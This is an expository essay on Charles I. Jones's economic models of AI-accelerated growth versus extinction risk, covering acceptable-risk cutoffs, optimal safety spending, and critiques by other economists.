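# Charles I. Jones on artificial intelligence, economic growth and existential risk

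## Jones's work on growth and the value of life before 2023

Charles I. "Chad" Jones is an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business who studies long-run economic growth. Since 2023 he has also written about existential risk from artificial intelligence, by which he means the chance that AI kills every human. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might end the human race. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking, while under another the acceptable chance falls to about 4 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) suggested that spending about 4 percent of GDP to lower the risk, similar to what the United States gave up during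 the Covid-19 pandemic, could be justified.

Both papers build on two lines of research that Jones had pursued for years, one on the sources of economic growth and one on the value of a year of life.

### Growth from ideas

Jones published his theory of growth in 1995. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines, but it can share the design of the first, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. Ideas in turn come from researchers, and they get harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write the theory in a form that amounts to this:

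growth rate of ideas = S / A^(1−φ)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Jones assumes φ is below 1. If φ is zero and a country's researchers find 100 ideas a year, they add 10 percent to a stock of 1,000 ideas but only 1 percent to a stock of 10,000. Growth holds steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which eventually requires a growing population.

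Machines that could do research would loosen this limit. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones remarked that AI doesn't need years of schooling and that "you can just spin up a million instances of it."

### AI as the latest stage of automation

Jones took up that possibility with Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Benjamin F. Jones of Northwestern University. Their working paper came out in October 2017 and became a book chapter in 2019. They treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through electricity to computer chips. This lets them check their models against history. In the simplest model of automation, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, growth speeds up as machines take over more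 tasks, and the owners of machines collect a rising share of income. Yet for most of the twentieth century, US growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable.

Aghion and colleagues solve this problem with an observation that William Baumol made in 1967. Where productivity rises fast, as in farming, prices fall and the sector shrinks as a share of the economy, while spending shifts toward whatever improves slowly. They assume that tasks complement one another, so that plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Output then depends on the "weak links", the essential tasks that are hard to improve. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are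 essential and expensive. The chapter offers computing as a cautionary example, since calculation speeds have risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War and economic growth has not accelerated.

The same reasoning applies to research, which is also a bundle of tasks. A single burst of automation in the laboratory raises the level of knowledge without changing the long-run growth rate, as long as φ is below 1, because human researchers soon become the bottleneck again. If automation never stops, however, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research effort keeps growing. The long-run growth rate of ideas becomes (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ), where g_S is growth in the number of researchers and g_C is the contribution from automation. In the 1995 theory g_C was zero, and long-run growth depended on population growth. Continuing automation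 could sustain it instead.

Could growth become explosive? The authors separate growth rates that rise forever but stay finite from a true singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. If machines do all the research, and φ is above zero, their equations produce the true singularity. They also show that full automation is not always necessary. With a production function in which tasks replace one another somewhat more easily than weak links do (economists call it Cobb-Douglas), the condition is:

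σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ) > 1

In this formula, α is the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do, β is the share of research tasks that they do, and σ is the strength with which ideas raise output. The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually grows when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which ideas eventually grow when capital grows by 1 percent. Their product is therefore the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in ideas eventually raises ideas again, through its effect on capital. If the product is above 1, each round of increases is larger than the last and growth keeps accelerating. If it is exactly 1, growth can be steady. If machines do half the tasks in both sectors and φ is also one half, the product is 2σ, so growth keeps accelerating for any σ above one half.

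The condition, however, assumes a production function that favors a singularity. With weak links, a singularity requires machines to take over every task. Aghion and colleagues call the weak-link case the natural one for research, partly because if capital could easily replace researchers, accumulating capital would already produce explosive growth without AI.

They add several other obstacles to explosive growth. If φ is zero or negative, because people have already found the easy ideas, even complete automation doesn't produce it. AI may be better at finding ideas, but there are no more of them to find. Physical laws limit some essential processes, such as how efficiently power plants can run. A superintelligence confined to thinking would raise output only modestly unless it also found ways to improve physical work. An appendix describes a case in which AI stops growth, because new technologies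 arrive so fast that each invention is obsolete almost at once and nobody pays for the human research needed to turn them into products. This result disappears if AI can do that research too.

The chapter does not mention extinction and treats superintelligence only as a possible source of growth. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, but only for the mathematics of an intelligence explosion.

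*The Costs of Economic Growth*, an undated early draft by Jones, opens with a passage from the judge Richard Posner on catastrophes that could wipe out the human race, and cites Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees on existential risks. The dangers listed in its introduction include nuclear war, laboratory-enhanced viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and accidents in particle physics, but not AI. The paper was in circulation by September 2009, when Hargaden (2009) drew attention to it in a blog post of the same name. Jones later retitled it "Life and Growth". It is part of his second line of research, which began with work on health care.

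### What a year of life is worth

US health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent around 2010. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argued that such a rise could be a rational response to rising incomes. As people consume more in a given year, the pleasure of further consumption falls quickly, but extra years of life do not lose their appeal in the same way. Hall and Jones asked whether an older and richer person would rather have "a third car, yet another television" or more time to enjoy what they already have. In their 2004 working paper, they projected that health would take 33 percent of US spending by mid-century.

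The argument needs a utility function, a formula that turns a level of consumption into a level of wellbeing. Jones's papers on risky technology, including those on AI, use this one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption per year and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which sets how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Death counts as zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so only the positive constant ū can make life better than death. As consumption rises, the negative term shrinks toward zero and wellbeing rises toward ū but never passes it. Economists call such utility bounded. When γ equals 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, and u(c) = ū + log c. Under this log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit.

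With γ = 2 and consumption c measured relative to that of an average American today, Jones gives ū a value of 7, so wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. Wellbeing cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now.

The 7 comes from evidence on what people pay for safety. If 10,000 people each give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This is the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is roughly the figure that US policymakers use. Jones spreads it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, and 250,000 divided by 40,000 is 6.25. A year of life is therefore worth about 6 years of consumption. In symbols:

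v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The term u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more dollar of consumption brings. Dividing a year's wellbeing by u′(c) converts it into dollars, and dividing again by c converts those dollars into years of consumption.

The most important property of v(c) for the later papers is that it rises as people get richer. With γ = 2, it goes from 6 to 13 when consumption doubles. A year of life brings only slightly more wellbeing (6.5 instead of 6), but an extra dollar brings only a quarter as much as before, so people will give up far more dollars to keep the year. With log utility, the same doubling raises v(c) only from 6 to about 6.7.

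### When a rich society should slow down

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, carried this reasoning over from health care to innovation. Some technologies save lives and others threaten them, and if the value of life rises faster than consumption, a society may do best to grow more slowly than it could. The April 2013 version of the paper begins with what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a growth rate ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the people who undertook it. To a close approximation, research is worthwhile as long as:

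ḡ > π/(1−π) × v(c)

With growth of 2 percent and a v(c) of 6, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 300. If consumption doubles with γ = 2, v(c) rises to 13 and the chance must be below about 1 in 650. People should therefore accept less risk as they get richer, and eventually society is rich enough that it should stop the research. With log utility it should also stop, but much later. With γ below 1 (and ū set to zero), v(c) stays constant, so research that is worthwhile at the start remains worthwhile forever. A disaster in this model kills one generation and another follows it, so the model does not yet address extinction.

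In Jones's fuller model, scientists choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Rising incomes make each prevented death worth more, while improving safety leaves fewer deaths to prevent. The income effect outweighs the safety effect if γ is greater than 1 plus the elasticity of mortality with respect to life-saving spending (the percentage by which deaths fall when such spending rises by 1 percent). Jones estimates that elasticity at between about 0.1 and 0.3, so a γ above roughly 1.3 is enough. Scientists and workers should then move steadily into the life-saving sector. Across the parameter values he tried, long-run consumption grew at between 33 and 79 percent of the feasible rate, averaging 56 percent. Total GDP growth need not slow, since life-saving goods count toward GDP.

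Health's share of US research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to around 25 percent in 2007, which fits the theory, though Jones grants that health research may simply have followed health spending, which could have grown for other reasons. The evidence on γ is mixed. Much work on asset prices and labor supply suggests values above 1, but two studies of how people shift consumption over time suggest a value below 1. Two studies that follow the value of life over time find it rising about twice as fast as income, consistent with a γ near 2, but a survey of many separate estimates found it rising more slowly than income, which would suggest a lower γ. This uncertainty matters more for the AI papers than for a theory of health budgets, because moving γ from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk of extinction in those papers from a third to a few percent.

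Jones's estimate of v(c), the value of a year of life relative to consumption, has also risen. In 2013 he put a year of life at $125,000 and consumption at $36,000, a ratio of 3.5. His later figure is 6, which by itself justifies more caution about deadly technology in his models.

*The A.I. Dilemma* joins the two lines of work. Jones cites his chapter with Aghion and Benjamin Jones, among other studies, for the idea that machines doing research might speed up growth, perhaps to a singularity. He draws on Hall and Jones and on "Life and Growth" to value the lives at stake. The decision rule is also nearly the same as before. The Russian roulette model compares v(c) with growth divided by the odds of a disaster, and the first model of 2023 replaces those odds with the annual extinction risk. Both the possible gain and the possible loss are now larger, with growth of 10 percent a year weighed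 against the death of everyone. Jones thinks an AI able to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous.

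## What extinction risk would faster growth be worth? The A.I. Dilemma, 2023 to 2024

Jones presented the paper on May 26, 2023, in a lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton series hosted by the economist Markus Brunnermeier. The talk already included the result that a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worth taking. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the working paper that November, and the journal *AER: Insights* published the article as *The AI Dilemma* in December 2024. The working paper contains two models, one about how long to use a dangerous AI and one about whether to use it at all.

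### When to switch the AI off

In the simple model, society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption at rate g and carries an annual extinction risk δ. Jones then collapses time. Society faces all the risk at once, and the survivors enjoy their higher consumption forever, with no further growth. Expected welfare is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives and the second is the wellbeing of a survivor, where c₀ is consumption today. Running the AI slightly longer adds wellbeing at the rate g × u′(c)c, from the extra consumption, and destroys it at the rate δ × u(c), from the extra risk. The two are equal when:

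v(c) = g/δ

So the AI should run until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss by the same factor.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the historical US rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. For δ he tries 1 percent and 2 percent, values he calls "completely made up". At 1 percent, g/δ is 10, while a year of life is worth 6 today. With log utility, u(c) and v(c) are the same number, and a year of 10 percent growth always adds 0.1 to wellbeing. At the start, a 1 percent chance of losing 6 is an expected loss of only 0.06, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer they have more to lose, and once wellbeing reaches 10 the expected loss is also 0.1. To reach that point, the logarithm of consumption must rise by 4, which means consumption grows 55-fold over 40 years. By comparison,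 US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Humanity survives 40 years of 1 percent risk with probability e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, which gives the 1-in-3 chance of extinction.

With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years and carries a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting v(c) of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Switching it on is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below about 1.7 percent, which is the 10 percent growth rate divided by 6.

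The 1-in-3 figure is the total risk that people with log utility have run by the best moment to stop. It is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is, or the most they would risk. The expected gain is modest, because a two-thirds chance of a wellbeing of 10 is worth 6.7, compared with 6 for doing nothing. If someone offered them the 55-fold increase as a single gamble, they should accept any risk up to 40 percent.

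The figure also depends on δ, the annual risk. Under log utility, Jones's formula implies that a safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because people run it for much longer. At an annual risk of 0.5 percent, they would run it for 140 years and face a total risk of 50 percent. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth rate or annual risk. The large gap between log utility and γ = 2 is therefore a more robust result than the 1-in-3 figure.

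Jones points out that rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. With γ = 2, a year of life for someone at half the average US level of consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so 10 percent growth would justify an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent. For someone at twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and even a 1 percent annual risk is too high.

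### A single gamble

The richer model treats AI as a yes-or-no decision with a one-time extinction risk, which society faces at the moment of adoption. Welfare, U, is the discounted wellbeing of everyone alive at each future date. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below the cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after subtracting the birth rate. Adding the 1 percent death rate makes the effective discount rate 2 percent.

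When γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A constant wellbeing of 7, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. People fall short of 7 by 1/c. Without AI this shortfall shrinks by 2 percent a year, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, leaving 325. With 10 percent growth the total is only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, leaving 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. A singularity makes consumption infinite and removes the shortfall at once, leaving the full 350 and raising the cutoff to 7.1 percent. Infinite wealth therefore justifies only about two percentage points more risk than 10 percent growth does.

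The working paper reports these cutoffs:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite wellbeing. The cutoff for a singularity is then 100 percent, meaning that any chance of survival, however small, would justify the risk.

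### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff for extinction risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, but that ceiling does not limit the value of extra years of life, which Jones says are "in the same units" as extinction risk. In its summary of the Princeton lecture, Markus' Academy calls this trading "lives vs lives".

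Almost none of the increase depends on faster growth. If mortality halved while consumption kept growing at 2 percent, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 26 percent. So for anyone with γ of 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk with AI rests on medical advances that lower mortality.

To model a society that cares more about the distant future, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. It approaches zero as the effective discount rate does, because extinction destroys an ever more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff instead rises above 90 percent. The effective discount rate is then 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it. A constant stream of wellbeing is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so the future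 with AI is worth about 11 times as much, and the cutoff is about 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent.

Much of that factor of 11 comes from population growth. The birth rate in the model is fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and welfare counts everyone alive. Jones anticipates this objection and gives a second example in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50 percent, which is still very high but far below 90 percent.

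Tom Houlden (2024), whom Jones thanks for comments on the working paper, describes another version in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on an effective altruism discussion site. This version separates the planner's discount rate from the rate at which people discount their own lives. If people discount their own future by 1 percent a year, a singularity that also doubles life expectancy justifies an extinction risk of about 25 percent.

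More strangely, mortality matters in the working paper's formula only through the number of people alive. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population stayed on its old path, the cutoff would fall back to 4.9 percent. Living to 200 would then add nothing to welfare in the formula, though most people would surely see some value in the extra century.

### How curved is utility?

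Since γ makes so much difference, it would help to measure it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tried to do so in July 2025, when discussing Jones's later paper on safety spending. The slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (misdated 2023 on the title page), use a relation that follows from Jones's utility function:

income elasticity of the value of life = γ + 1/v(c)

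The left side is the percentage by which the dollar value of a life rises when income rises by 1 percent. Citing four studies, Lashkari puts it between 0.5 and 1. If v(c) is 6, subtracting one sixth from that range gives a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, below even the γ of 1 in log utility. But the same calculation gives a γ of about 1.8 for the two studies that found the value of life rising about twice as fast as income.

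The slides do not pursue what a γ below 1 would mean for the AI decision, but it follows from the simple model. As people get richer, v(c) approaches 1/(1−γ) instead of rising without limit. If g/δ is larger than that, or equivalently if g(1−γ) exceeds δ, society should never stop using AI. Expected welfare rises with every additional year of use, even as the chance that anyone survives falls toward zero. With 10 percent growth and an annual risk of 1 percent, this condition holds across Lashkari's whole range, since g(1−γ) runs from 2 to 7 percent.

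Few people would accept that advice, and Jones argues against low values of γ partly on such grounds. He finds it "unappealing" that a γ of 1 or less would justify any gamble short of certain death in exchange for a singularity, and adds that a large economics literature concentrates on γ above 1. The first reason judges an assumption by its conclusion, so it is not evidence of what people want. The available evidence comes from incomes that people actually have, while the AI gamble concerns consumption 10 or 50 times higher. The model uses one γ for both, although the data don't show that the same value applies at such high consumption.

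Houlden passes on an argument by Philip Trammell that the ceiling on wellbeing may rise as new products appear. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought today's medicines. If AI speeds up the invention of such products, it could raise the ceiling, and a higher risk might be acceptable even with γ = 2.

### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

Another weakness of the simple model is that consumption stops growing when the AI stops, which makes AI look better than it should because the only alternative to risky growth is no growth. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. This matters most when utility is nearly logarithmic, where the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. At an annual risk of 1 percent, that reduces the total extinction risk from about 31 percent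 to 14 percent. With more strongly curved utility, the AI is no longer worth using at all. Ordinary growth makes less difference if AI brings growth much faster than 10 percent.

Houlden also asks whether society should wait, assuming that AI brings growth of 30 percent and that a six-month pause lowers the annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Because the pause delays AI's benefits, it is worthwhile only if utility is weakly curved and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while in others it lowers that value by around 0.4 percent.

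If society can choose how long to pause, and each year of waiting lowers the annual risk by about 10 percent, waiting 5 or even 13 years is best in some cases. A 13-year pause cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.27 percent. The original post found no reason to pause in many other cases, but Houlden added a correction on August 14, 2025. The code had settled on the best of the nearby options and missed better ones further away. With the code corrected, pausing is worthwhile in some of those cases, so the original table understates the case for waiting. All of these results assume that safety improves during a pause, which Houlden says would take investment in safety research as well as time.

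### A much lower cutoff

Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business reach a far stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover to 30 percent with one, and discount the future at 3 percent. In their baseline, with γ = 1.5, the highest acceptable one-time extinction risk is 0.28 percent. (One sentence of the paper has 0.0028 percent, but this is a slip, since the table and later discussion both have 0.28.) The cutoff is about 0.001 percent, or 1 in 87,000, with γ = 2, and 45 percent with log utility.

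Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth than Jones does, which ought to raise the cutoff, but they also place a much higher value on life, and this explains the difference in results. Jones sets the constant ū to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and they treat life at that minimum as worth nothing. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which looks like annual consumption in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5 and 47,000 when γ is 2, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. At $40,000 of annual consumption, a year of life is worth about $17 million or nearly $2 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000.

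Repeating their calculation with a value of 6 raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 percent to 7.8 percent at γ = 2. Nearly all of the gap comes from the value of a year of life, and the evidence on that value favors Jones. So their figures give little reason to think that his cutoffs are too high.

Growiec and Prettner's paper is more useful on matters that Jones leaves aside. Extinction might come long after an AI takes control, for instance because its goals drift or side effects of rapid growth build up. In the baseline, even certain extinction is acceptable if it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. This is equivalent to the 0.28 percent cutoff, since at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 carries only about 0.28 percent of the weight. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that AI would necessarily reduce other dangers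 to life, since it could help design pathogens as well as vaccines, or make nuclear escalation easier.

### Is extinction worse than everyone's death?

Jones ends the working paper by listing several omissions. Investment in safety could lower the risk, a possibility he studies in his 2025 paper. It might also be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can before applying calculations like his. He concedes that his models treat a 10 percent chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones says counting it as worse could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

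Lashkari raises the same question in the slides, and Growiec and Prettner give one reason to think the two risks differ. They cite work by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, according to which evolution should favor more caution about risks that strike everyone together than about equal risks that strike people separately. A lineage can survive losing a tenth of its members in every generation, but not a single event that kills them all. If this is right, Jones's calibration would understate how much people should pay to avoid extinction, because it uses only the prices they put on their own safety.

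Jones scores extinction as zero. A lower score would change the cutoffs by an amount that depends on how much lower it is, and the richer model gives a rough idea of the effect. If society scored extinction as a loss as large as the whole value of the future with AI, every cutoff would fall by exactly half, to about 2.4 percent for 10 percent growth with γ = 2, and to 14.5 percent if AI also halved mortality.

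## How much to spend on reducing the risk: the 2025 paper

*The A.I. Dilemma* asks whether society should use a dangerous AI at all. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build it and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He took up the question after OpenAI's o1 Pro solved in five minutes a growth problem that had taken him a couple of hours. In a September 2025 talk, published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he recalled realizing that AI was "changing a lot faster than I thought."

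### The comparison with Covid-19

Covid-19 killed roughly 0.3 percent of Americans, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP trying to avoid it. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. If giving up 4 percent of GDP was reasonable in the pandemic, spending a similar share to reduce the risk from AI might be reasonable too.

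Jones grants that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the lost output removed. Jones defends the 4 percent with a 2020 paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow. Using early estimates of Covid mortality (0.44 percent), they found that society would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths. Jones said in the San Francisco talk that 4 percent was "if anything conservative" by that standard.

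A short calculation supports the same point without the pandemic. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is around 5 percent of GDP a year. The calculation counts only what living people would pay for their own survival. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the value of future generations.

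But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and spending may not remove all of it. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the calculation "incomplete" for this reason. The model in the 2025 paper is meant to address this limitation.

### The model

The model has one period of T years, ten in the baseline, during which people spend a share s of GDP on mitigation and consume the rest. At the end they face a one-time extinction risk δ. Survivors live out their lives. The risk falls with spending:

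δ = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1−ξ)^(Ts)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove (unrelated to the φ of growth theory). The effectiveness of spending is ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. The exponent Ts is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Unlimited spending would therefore lower the risk to 0.5 percent, and spending one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent.

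People should spend until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing in lost consumption as it gains in safety. For small amounts of spending, Jones approximates the answer as:

s ≈ φδ₀V − 1/(ξT)

V is the value, in years of consumption, of the life that remains at the end of the period. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. In ten years, someone who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40, and after some discounting V is about 120. The removable risk is half of 1 percent, so eliminating it is worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP, which Jones calls the willingness to pay. The second term, 1/(0.5 × 10), subtracts 20 percentage points because mitigation is imperfect, which leaves 40 percent of GDP.

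The exact answer is 15.8 percent of GDP. The approximation is accurate only for small amounts, and 40 percent of GDP isn't small. It understates how quickly returns diminish as the easiest risks disappear, and correcting that alone brings the share down to about 21 percent. It also leaves out the fact that giving up consumption hurts more as people have less, which accounts for the rest of the gap. At 15.8 percent, the remaining extinction risk is 0.67 percent.

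Jones then changes one assumption at a time. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9 percent. If the danger is 20 years away, the share is 10.2 percent a year, since there is more time to spend. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5 percent.

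The model can also recommend spending nothing. This happens when even the first dollar isn't worth it, which is approximately when:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If either ξ or φ were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. He repeated the simulations with one future generation included and with an initial risk of up to 10 percent.

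| | Baseline ranges | One future generation | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The best level of spending falls between zero and 1 percent in hardly any runs, so it is usually either a great deal or nothing. The 8.1 percent is an average of the best choices for 10 million worlds, each with known parameters. A real society has to choose one amount without knowing which world it lives in, and the average may not be the best choice.

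### How effective is the spending?

The paper's opening estimate is much lower than 15.8 percent. It comes from an exact version of the condition for the best share:

s/(1−s) = η × δ × value of life

The new term, η (eta), is the elasticity of extinction risk with respect to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones calls it "plausible" that η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8 percent. But in the baseline simulation η is 0.275, 27 times as high as 0.01, and across the cases in his table it ranges from 0.058 to 0.701.

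Neither value is based on data. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, and listed the evidence on effectiveness among his open questions. Lashkari put two question marks over the 0.01. Jones also became more cautious between drafts. In January 2025 he called spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP "likely optimal", but in the March version he wrote that it "could be optimal".

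Another problem is how the model counts the cost. By Jones's numbers, spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of it is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, so removing half is worth 30 percent, less than a third of the cost. Yet the recommended spending is more than a year's GDP, since 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP.

The discrepancy comes from a mismatch of units. A period lasts ten years, and the formula includes ten years of spending when calculating the benefit of mitigation. But it values life in single years of consumption (180) when it should use ten-year periods (18), so people in effect pay for only one of the ten years. If the cost covers all ten, the first dollar in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice is to spend nothing. Among the other cases in Jones's table, some spending would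 still be justified only in the one with a future generation. By a rough calculation, it would also be justified in only about 15 percent of the baseline simulations. The same correction reduces the opening estimate from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to 0.18 percent.

With the corrected cost and the other baseline values unchanged, safety spending is still worthwhile if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians, the best share is again around 8 percent of GDP. But a 1 percent risk is no longer enough to justify very large sums under Jones's baseline assumptions. The best amount to spend now depends much more on how large the risk is and how much spending can reduce it.

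In talks, Jones usually makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of US GDP, is easy to justify. Over ten years that comes to about $3,000 per American. With the life that remains after ten years valued at $7.5 million per person, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.04 percentage points. The baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 0.01 points, so the first trillion dollars would have to reduce the risk by about four times as much as Jones assumes. That is quite possible, because early money can go to the cheapest and most promising measures, but it is a guess about safety research and can't be derived from the value of life.

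### What governments pay to avoid asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly more in reducing the risk but doubts that governments will spend nearly as much as he proposes. Covid precautions mostly protected the people who took them, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction, by contrast, protects everyone else too. Chevalier therefore looks at asteroid strikes, where one country's prevention would also protect the others.

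NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 its DART mission changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the annual risk of an impact fatal to all or a large part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's program has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which would avoid about 4,000 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. If the program cost $3 billion, a generous estimate, that is about $0.75 million per life saved. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

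The comparison assumes constant returns, meaning that another $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first. If it would have bought much less, stopping there would be consistent with a far higher value of life. A second successful deflection test would surely teach less than the first did, so $0.75 million is better read as a bargain price than as the most Americans would pay. Chevalier acknowledges that weaker returns would raise the figure but still thinks spending is probably low.

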